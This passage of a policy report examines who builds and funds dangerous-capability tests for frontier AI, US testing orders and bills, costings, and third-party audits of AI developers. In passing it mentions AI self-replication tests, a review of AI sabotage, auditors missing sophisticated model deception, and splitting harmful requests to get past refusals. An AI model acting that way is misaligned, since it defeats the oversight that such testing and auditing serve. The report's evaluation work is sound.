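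However, the AI Office is also paying outsiders to help choose the threat model and the threshold for action, the first and last of the seven choices described earlier. It needs enough expertise of its own to disagree with these contractors. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the unit may find the cyber contractors' work easier to judge than the biologists'.

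The same forum post claims that firms that know the paperwork win tenders by default, even though they lack AI expertise. Its author runs a procurement company and was offering to help applicants. The CBRN award is some evidence against this, because the winners specialize in AI safety and biological threats.

### British grants and bounties

Most of the published British schemes fund research in general. The £5 million Challenge Fund (Werner, 2025, *UK Launches £5M AI Security Challenge Fund to Tackle Critical Risks*) supports universities and non-profits. The AI Security Institute offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the money would cover 25 to 100 projects. Applicants propose their own research, which may include tests for cyberattacks or misuse, and a member of the institute's staff helps shortlisted applicants improve their proposals.

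The earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants paid for work on protecting society and infrastructure from AI failures. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gives the total as £8.5 million, including £4 million for the first phase. AISI chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications.

The AI Security Institute also tried buying tests one at a time. In late 2024 it invited people to propose tests of whether AI systems could act dangerously by themselves, for example by copying themselves across the internet. People with promising ideas got £2,000 for computing. The institute then expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for each successful test, which implies roughly 30 to 75 hours' work. Ideas were due by 14 December and finished tests by 15 March, so a builder could go from proposal to working test in three months.

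That bounty did not cover cyber or biological tests. Extending it to harmless cyber puzzles would be reasonable, because the agency can easily discard bad entries. Extending it to dangerous biology would be a poor idea, because an open competition would encourage strangers to write sensitive questions on their own computers, and the losers would keep their copies.

Foundations can offer longer-term support than any of these schemes. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Mueller and Donoughe don't give the sum, but they say the grant lets the group plan further ahead, invest more in technical work and hire. A foundation can keep a team together between government contracts, but it can't give the team classified information about attackers. If one foundation supports many of the builders, their competing designs may share the same assumptions.

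### What outsiders do better

The strongest argument for paying outside groups is that the right experts are scarce and rarely want to become civil servants. A test of laboratory skills might need a specialist in one family of viruses for three days a year. A contractor can pay for that time, while an agency would struggle to justify a permanent post. Few government units could grow as fast as SecureBio's AI team, which tripled in size in 2025.

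Outside groups can also try different designs. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises earlier scientific misuse benchmarks for covering a narrow range of fields and testing recall of facts more than realistic misuse. Its own benchmark covers 12 disciplines and follows misuse through every stage. It also replaces the usual AI judge with one that looks up relevant information before scoring. According to the paper, this judge agrees with experts more closely than other methods do. An agency with one in-house team would be less likely to have its method challenged in this way.

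SecureBio completed its April assessment with one week's access to the model because it already had the tests and the staff. Starting a new project takes much longer. The Challenge Fund allows up to 12 weeks to consider a first application, four to six weeks to prepare a full one, 12 more for a decision and four to begin after signing. Work could therefore take 34 weeks, or nearly eight months, to start, and some benchmarks have become outdated in less time. An agency that wants speed should arrange contracts before it needs them, as NIST did with its ordering agreement.

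Independence from government is more valuable when officials stop an agency from publishing. Scale released general findings about frontier models in October 2026, when the NIST centre had apparently published no assessment of an American model since June. A university with a grant would have even more freedom to publish. A contractor may have less than either, because the agency can reserve the right to approve publication.

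### Money that runs out and tests that nobody maintains

Short-term funding affects which groups can apply and how long a test lasts. The Challenge Fund normally pays at the end of a project, after the institute approves a final report. A small non-profit would therefore have to find up to £200,000 in advance, though the institute may agree to pay in stages. Staged payments should be standard for benchmarks. A contract can also include optional extra years, so the agency can continue a good test without a new competition.

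Even a useful benchmark can be neglected. TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development*, a page on a small site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the leader on the chemistry benchmark ChemBench, with 66%, and shows no update for 13 months. Stronger models have appeared since, but the page doesn't give their scores. The tracker may be out of date, so this doesn't prove that ChemBench's builders have abandoned the benchmark.

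RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in biology, where many benchmark tasks no longer show what models can newly do. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk. An agency may therefore be able to renew a test by replacing the uninformative tasks and keeping the difficult ones. It should budget for this from the start and require the builder to hand over the questions, answer key and software if the builder stops maintaining them.

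Grants contribute to duplicated work because each applicant chooses its own subject. *SciHazard* lists five earlier benchmarks or datasets with the same two weaknesses. Some repetition is useful, because an agency can trust a ranking of models more if two groups test the same skill with different questions and get the same order. Five more sets of textbook questions would add much less. Agencies could keep a shared list of existing tests, with short descriptions of the private ones, and ask applicants what theirs would add. They can also require a common format, as the British bounty did by asking for tests that worked with its Inspect software.

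### Dangerous questions and missing models

The more organisations hold a set of dangerous questions, the more likely one of them is to leak it. Suppose each holder has an independent 2% chance of a leak in any year. Over three years, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with one holder and about 30% with six (1 − 0.98¹⁸). If each of the six held only a different sixth of the questions, a leak would be just as likely, but each leak would expose at most a sixth of the set.

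The agency can assemble the full set of questions on its own computers and run the test there. NIST's AITE programme does much the same in other subjects, using what ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls sequestered data. For the most sensitive questions, the contract should also require security checks on staff and an inspection of the contractor's computers before anyone starts writing.

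Outside builders also have trouble getting access to models. SecureBio assessed an unreleased model with its biological filters off, but had access only from 2 to 9 April. A week is enough to run finished tests, but leaves little time to find out why a model failed or to improve elicitation. Grant-funded teams usually have only an ordinary customer's access.

The agency could solve part of this by running the builder's test through its own access to the developer's models, so that the builder doesn't need the model and the developer doesn't need to see the questions. The builder could check its software for faults beforehand on an open-weight model. But somebody with the right expertise still has to read the unreleased model's attempts, because a refusal, a software fault and a real lack of skill can all produce a score of zero. Agencies should therefore negotiate access for named contractors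 when they make agreements with developers. The EU has a firmer basis for this, because the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

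## Where in the US government the work could sit, and what it would cost

The US government can build its own tests outside NIST. In June 2026 President Trump put security agencies in charge of measuring how well AI models can hack, and gave NIST an advisory role. Members of Congress have discussed moving the NIST centre to another part of the Department of Commerce, or out of the department.

### What Executive Order 14409 says about testing

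In May, the president scrapped an order that would have put models through an extended government review, after a last-minute call from his AI adviser, David Sacks, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. The less strict order he signed on 2 June gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to complete two testing tasks, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

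Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting a shorter list of officials that doesn't include NIST.

The second task was a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who receive early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

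The order doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. It states that its testing section must not be read as creating a compulsory licence, and it doesn't specify what happens if a test shows that a model is dangerous. It also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources.

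### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Under the order, the framework sets the terms on which developers submit models for testing, and the test itself is the NSA's benchmark. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes the framework as one for testing whether models can be used to hack.

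The White House has published neither. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. The government must keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models and have encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they will release. This makes it less likely that the released version differs from the one the government tested, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

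The framework excludes open-weight models, possibly because early access for selected partners makes little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to download. But testing before release is more useful for open models, because nobody can recall them after a bad result, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release test results or say who took part. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

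The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. In Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without any law behind it. The government replied on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

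| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July |
| A draft executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The earliest messages predate the framework by five weeks, so officials were already clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules.

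The government has withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security, which protects only classified information. But The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and the framework was not. Either that report was wrong, or officials have classified at least part of the framework.

Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for the framework. Developers who knew the questions and the threshold could train on the questions or aim to score just below the threshold. But publishing the rules on confidentiality, or the general kinds of model covered, would do little to help an attacker. Smaller developers that officials haven't invited to a briefing could use that information to work out whether the framework applies to them.

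### The White House takes a larger part

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will cover biosecurity, which the June order left out, and will consider whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches. None of the members the article names comes from NIST. The group has 120 days to report to the president, so the deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

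The NIST centre has moved closer to the White House, though only informally. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story about the centre's new reporting line, doesn't identify the White House office involved. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. UK AISI did test Astra before release, so the request hasn't ended its access. But the United States could lose a useful second opinion if it delays testing by UK AISI, the better-funded of the two institutes.

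White House officials are also handling the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but it relies on the companies' own controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates for putting those controls in place.

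### Possible homes for the tests

The NSA is the strongest candidate for the cyber tests. Its staff can check a model's behavior against secret intelligence about real attackers, and they already have secure computers for storing test items. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, so if a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA may want to exploit it even though hospitals and other users need it fixed.

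The NSA's director also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the proposal for outside assessors mentioned earlier, objects to one official having both roles and suggests research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. An assessor in that position could correct a faulty answer key without much risk, but might hesitate to tell its main customer that the whole test was badly designed.

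For biological, chemical and nuclear tests, the Department of Energy looks more suitable. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and are used to guarding dangerous information. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre there, and points to the department's national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also directs the department, and defence and intelligence officials, to work with industry on securing advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing. But a department that shares supercomputers with AI companies may not want to embarrass them, and its scientists know more about weapons than about getting the best performance out of a language model.

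Lawmakers have also mentioned the State Department and the Department of Defense. State's expertise is in diplomacy, which would help compare results with allies but not produce them. Defense would be testing products it also wants to buy and use.

A separate office within Commerce would be a smaller change. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license private auditors. The centre's director would no longer need NIST's approval and might see the Commerce Secretary more often. But the department's main purpose would still be economic growth, and the centre would lose some of the trust NIST has earned through decades of measurement. It would also be further from the statisticians who wrote AI 800-3.

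The White House could get a test result to the president fastest. But it has no laboratories, and one phone call can change its priorities, as happened in May. It could therefore coordinate tests well, but it is poorly suited to storing ten years of comparable results.

Any move would also risk losing staff, which would be hard on a small unit that has gone a year without a stable director. Dividing the work might be safer. The NSA could hold the cyber test items and an Energy Department laboratory the biological ones, while NIST set the statistical rules and checked a sample of the answer keys. This would require the two secretive agencies to give NIST's staff access, but the June order only requires them to consult NIST.

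### Two bills and two ideas of the centre

Congress hasn't yet established the centre in law. The House bill to do so, H.R. 9363, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it in NIST. The text that went to committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would direct the centre to arrange voluntary evaluations, classified or not, of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It would also require a definition of the covered AI systems to be published within 180 days, whereas the threshold under the June order is secret.

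The bill authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress gives the centre now, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The bill also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study moving the centre elsewhere in the department or making it an agency of its own.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill unanimously. Its sponsor, Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs. Transformer reports instead that a House rule, which limited the bill's authorisation to $20 million, stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Both accounts may be partly right, since the rule would explain why Obernolte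 gave up an amendment that the committee's senior Democrat supported. FedScoop reports that Obernolte and Trahan put the same $100 million a year in their own draft act, for fiscal 2027 to 2029.

The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would give the centre a different job, which is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The centre would catalogue existing benchmarks, check how well they work, and give federal agencies the resources to run their own evaluations. The bill also provides for a programme of testbeds, which are facilities for running repeatable tests, and for one that NIST and the Department of Energy would run jointly to discover new materials, not to measure dangerous abilities.

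Checking existing benchmarks would be valuable because many contain errors, but it would not by itself give the centre a test for the next dangerous model. This bill is closer to the view of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the centre should concentrate on standards. In July, however, he told the House Science Committee that the government needs an organisation that can recruit talented people for "tours of duty" to test and evaluate models, and that this takes money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes him as supporting more resources for the centre. The two positions are compatible if he regards testing as a way to develop better standards. They conflict when the centre has to choose between writing a standard and testing a new model, as it often does on its present budget.

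Neither bill is law. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's vote on 25 June as the last action on H.R. 9363. Four senators introduced the Senate bill on 26 February, and it went to the Commerce Committee that day. Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027.

### What $10, $20 and $100 million would buy

Obernolte's uncertainty about the right figure is understandable, because nobody has published what the centre pays per employee or per test. The costing below is therefore only an illustration, based on numbers given earlier and on guesses, which are labelled in the first table.

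| Item | Assumed cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist for a year | $300,000 | A guess, including benefits and office costs. H.R. 9363 would let the centre pay a few experts up to the vice president's salary |
| One set of tests, built or thoroughly renewed | $1 million | A guess between the EU's CBRN tender (€600,000 a year) and the cap on Signature Science's orders ($3 million) |
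| One laboratory trial with about 150 beginners | $2 million | Hong and colleagues' 22,600 hours of participants' time, at a guessed $25 an hour, plus a guessed 2.5 times as much for staff, laboratory and materials |
| A full cyber test of one model | $400,000 | Forty networks, ten attempts at each, and UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, at a guessed $10 per million tokens |

With these costs, an agency might divide its money as follows:

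| | $10 million | $20 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20 ($6m) | 34 ($10.2m) | 150 ($45m) |
| Sets of tests | 2 ($2m) | 3 ($3m) | 15 ($15m) |
| Laboratory trials | None | 1 ($2m) | 4, and one much larger ($20m) |
| Models given the full cyber test | 5 ($2m) | 12 ($4.8m) | 50 ($20m) |

The smallest budget pays for a competent cyber team that contracts out a little biology work. It could cover a laboratory trial only by cutting something else, such as all of its computing. The middle budget adds one trial, which would be too small to detect a doubling of beginners' chances of success. A trial that could reliably detect that would need about 880 people. At the same price per person, it would cost about $12 million, which is more than the entire smallest budget.

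The results depend heavily on the guesses. If a specialist costs $400,000, the $6 million for staff pays for 15 people instead of 20. If tokens cost $2 per million, a full cyber test costs $80,000, and the agency could test five times as many models for the same money. Developers might also waive the charge for models they submit voluntarily. The estimate leaves out secure buildings, security clearances and all the centre's other duties, so a real agency would get less testing for its money than the table shows.

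Hiring may be a tighter limit than money. Kratsios told the committee that the specialists could easily earn more in the private sector. H.R. 9363 would allow special pay for at most 15 of them, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove that cap as well. An agency with $100 million would have to hire most of its 150 specialists at ordinary government pay. If it could hire only 60, it would do better to spend the leftover money on contractors to build the benchmarks than to leave the posts empty, provided enough of the 60 could judge the contractors' work.

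### Would better tests have changed the Mythos and Fable decisions?

A larger budget would be partly wasted if officials ignored the results. The NIST centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in summer 2026. According to Transformer, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Another White House adviser pushed for terms friendlier to industry. The centre also played only a marginal part in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

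Test results may still have mattered. The Congressional Research Service describes the suspended model as "showing advanced cyber capabilities", so evidence about its abilities probably started the argument, even if the advisers' rivalries decided it. That evidence may not have come from the centre, because Anthropic and UK AISI had also tested Mythos models. The centre hasn't published its results, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ignored a clear finding or received an ambiguous one.

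Stopping foreign nationals from using a model protects American hospitals only if the attackers among them can't get similar help elsewhere. A better test could have checked this by having the restricted model and the best downloadable one attack the same networks. If the restricted model succeeded in 60% of its attempts and the downloadable one in 55%, the restriction would achieve little and would also take the better model away from foreign defenders. If the figures were 60% and 5%, the case for the restriction would be much stronger. The president's advisers would still have had to weigh the diplomatic and commercial consequences, but they would have had less reason to disagree about the facts.

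The June order attaches a weak consequence to a test. If a model crosses the NSA's threshold, the government asks for early access, but the developer can refuse. H.R. 9363 would give the centre's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director could at least make sure that findings reached the people deciding. Congress could go further and require officials who restrict or approve a model to explain in writing how they used the test results. Officials would still make the decision, but would find it harder to ignore an inconvenient score.

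But another clause of the same bill prohibits every level of government from using information that a developer gives the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. This would encourage companies to cooperate, since they would risk less by handing over a model. The text doesn't make clear whether such information includes what the centre finds by testing a voluntarily submitted model, for example that the model can break into hospital computer systems. If so, giving the centre better access to a model would further limit what the government could do with the centre's findings.

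## Who may audit with these tests, and who pays the auditor

Government testers mostly see the models that developers choose to submit. They seldom see how a developer guards those models, which versions its own staff use, or how it decided that a release was safe. A private auditor could check all of this every year at every large developer. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and California has passed laws on who may carry them out.

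### What an audit adds to a score

An auditor checking the developer's claim that its model reached the guarded server in only two of forty networks would first ask for access to the model, the test records and the people who ran the test. In most outside assessments today, evaluators get only the access an ordinary customer has. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors secure access to non-public information. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in a bigger market for audits.

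With the records, the auditor can rerun a sample of the forty networks and see whether it gets the developer's result. It can find out whether the team ran the test several times and published only the lowest score. It can also check that the tested model is the one on sale by comparing the statistical patterns of their answers.

The auditor then tests the safeguards by attacking the filters as a determined criminal would. It also checks how securely the company stores the model, because a thief who copies it can run it without any filters. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

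They warn auditors not to treat a sound finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. The model on sale may be well controlled while staff use a more dangerous one internally. An engineer may give the audited model a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. If a model refuses to attack a hospital, criminals may still get its help by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests from several accounts.

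At the end of the audit, the auditor writes an opinion that states what it examined, what it left out, how confident it is and what the company should fix. The opinion also lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings, and lapses when they change. The board gets the full report and the public gets a summary. One lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit, including the subcontractors' work.

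### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, plus some documents and interviews | Skills that take sophisticated elicitation, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
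| 2, moderate | Months | Also samples of logs, computing records, safety documents and staff from several departments | Problems in areas it didn't sample, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several audit teams | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million a year |

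They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately, and they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first examples. Level 4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat.

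The computing for one full cyber test on forty networks could use up an entire level 1 fee, since it came to $400,000 in the previous section's costing. The developer would then have to supply the computing, or the auditor would have to run a smaller test and risk understating the danger.

### What auditors would need from government

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules written by others. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to audit against, and few substantive requirements in existing law. An AI auditor therefore often has to check a company against the company's own policy. If that policy promises stronger safeguards once a model gets through 35 of the 40 networks, a developer whose model gets through 34 can pass the audit without strengthening its safeguards.

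For cyber tests, a government could specify:

- the attacker, and the access the attacker starts with
- the least effort an auditor must make, in tools, attempts and computing
- whether the networks have defenders
- the score that requires action, and what to do when the margin of error includes it
- how to contain the model during the test, and whom to tell about unknown software flaws

Biological tests need some different rules. The auditor has to know what evidence is sufficient when the feared attacker is a beginner, and what is sufficient when the attacker is a trained scientist. It also has to know who may hold questions whose answers are dangerous and, if it runs a trial with people, what the control group may use. Where a test depends on classified information about attackers, officials would have to write an unclassified specification or run that part of the test themselves.

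The auditor also has to know whom to warn, and how soon, if it finds a serious danger before release. Otherwise its confidentiality agreement with the developer might keep it silent.

Companies aim at whatever detailed rules measure, and the rules soon fall behind the models. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals stable and let the practices change. For cyber tests, this could mean keeping the same attacker and threshold in the official guidance but replacing the test networks every few months.

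### When the developer chooses its auditor

Suppose an auditor charges a developer $500,000 a year and hopes to keep the work for five years. An unwelcome opinion puts $2.5 million at risk, even if the developer never mentions it. The auditor may also lose early access to the next model, which it needs to keep its expertise current. A rule against tying the fee to the result is necessary, but it doesn't remove this pressure, because the developer can hire another auditor next year.

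Other professions limit the share of an auditor's yearly fees that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. There are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other kinds of work. They would also require auditors to publish their conflicts of interest and make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Lead auditors would be barred from holding shares in the company they audit, although many of the best-qualified people own such shares.

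Under the proposal, somebody other than the developer would pay for audits at level 3 and above. The proposed sources of money are insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers and an industry levy. Insurers have good reason to want accurate findings, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI from their coverage altogether, and there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works.

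### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for a random selection of the plants.

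At those plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also arranged back-checks, in which independent technicians remeasured pollution at some plants after the auditor left. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when about 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and their more honest reports led the plants to cut their pollution.

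The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement random assignment would have brought without the back-checks, or the back-checks without central payment.

### Would the same rules work for AI developers?

AI developers choose and pay their evaluators, as the plants did their auditors, so the evaluators face the same incentive. But AI models are harder to measure than pollution. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, whereas an AI model's score also depends on how the evaluator elicits its capabilities.

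Back-checks are still possible if the developer keeps a frozen copy of the audited model. Suppose an auditor makes ten attempts on each of ten networks and reports 5 successes in 100. A second team repeats the test on the same networks and gets 20. The standard error of the difference is at most:

√( (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 100 ) = 0.046

The 15-point gap is more than three times that, so luck is a poor explanation. But the gap doesn't show whether the auditor was dishonest or bad at elicitation. In either case, a regulator could make the auditor repeat the work, and punish only when the records show that somebody hid a result.

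Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. With five equally qualified auditors, each has a one in five chance of getting the same job next year, whatever it reports this year. If only two groups can test a model's knowledge of virology, each can expect to audit the same developer every other year, on average. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised groups and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety.

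The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence that letting a firm choose and pay its own auditor can corrupt the findings, but they don't show how much a reform would improve AI audits. Back-checks would be the easiest part to adopt, because an agency could start with one or two audits a year without first reorganising the audit market.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes bringing two of the Gujarat reforms to AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms that meet minimum standards and supervise them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors, including firms new to the market. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign the auditor. Back-checks aren't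 among the paper's four recommendations, though a body that supervises auditors could add them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh don't propose that a federal agency do the audits, because they expect agencies' neutral technical oversight to erode. They argue that two Supreme Court decisions weaken agencies' expertise and independence. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to have the government supervise private auditors instead, a role they think it can still play well.

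The clearinghouse would be federal too, so it would also be open to political pressure. A president who can dismiss the head of a testing agency can probably dismiss the head of a clearinghouse, who could then withdraw accreditation from an unpopular auditor. But a clearinghouse offers fewer chances to interfere. An official can soften one report on a model more easily than several private firms' reports at once, and if a lottery assigns the auditors, outsiders can check the draw. These safeguards only work if the law sets out the grounds for removing an auditor. Congress would also be wise to spell out the clearinghouse's other powers, since after *Loper Bright* courts will no longer defer to its reading of a vague clause.

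Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit body outside the government, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could pay more than government salaries, which would ease the hiring problem that limits the NIST centre. But this form also raises the constitutional question. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected the accounting board's members from dismissal, although it let the board continue.

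The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness because the developers most in need of an audit are the least likely to volunteer, and those that join bear costs their rivals avoid. Government buyers could counter this by purchasing only from developers in the scheme, and Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits in public procurement. Reaching companies that sell nothing to the government would take a legal duty.

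Developers could also object to showing their most valuable secrets to an outside auditor, especially one that audited a competitor last year. A clearinghouse could let each developer reject one or two auditors without giving a reason, as lawyers can with jurors, and have auditors work on the developer's premises. Drawing lots among all accredited firms might send biologists to test a model's hacking abilities, so the clearinghouse would have to run a separate lottery for each specialty, where the pool may contain only two or three firms.

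### What laboratory accreditation can and can't do

NIST already accredits private laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which charges them fees. Assessors visit a laboratory, examine its staff, equipment and procedures, and may have it measure a sample whose correct value they know. Accreditation covers only particular test methods, so a laboratory accredited to test building materials can't use that accreditation to vouch for encryption software.

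In encryption testing, companies choose their auditors, but the government sets the standard and makes the final decision. A company that wants to sell certain encryption products to the federal government pays an accredited laboratory to test them against a published federal standard. The laboratory sends its report to a government programme, which reviews it before issuing a certificate.

NIST could do something similar for AI by sending every applicant the same open-weight model and the same ten networks. A laboratory that gets the model through one network when most others get it through four probably isn't good enough at elicitation. This exercise would be cheap and would test the skill AI auditors most need.

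An accreditation trial wouldn't test a laboratory's honesty, because a laboratory seeking accreditation has good reason to try hard, but may try less hard for a client that wants a low score. NIST also needs a written test method before it can accredit laboratories to use that method. Encryption has a published standard, but the government's cyber benchmark is classified and NIST's guidance on uplift studies is still a draft.

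### The new state laws, and who sets the tests

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must choose and hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which described the bill before it was signed, says the auditor can have no financial tie to the developer except its fee, which can't depend on the results.

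The Illinois law seems to leave the choice of tests largely to the developer and its auditor. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, following "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The act requires the developer to publish its own safety framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit more broadly, as an examination of the model's risks and the developer's response to them. An auditor might never need to run a cyber test under Skadden's description, but it would be hard to avoid one under Crowell & Moring's.

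The Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in May that nothing in the state's AI bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then amended the bill, and the final law requires auditors to demonstrate competence, including technical expertise. The trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". TechNet represents companies that would rather not be audited, but its objection is fair as long as auditors have no agreed test to apply.

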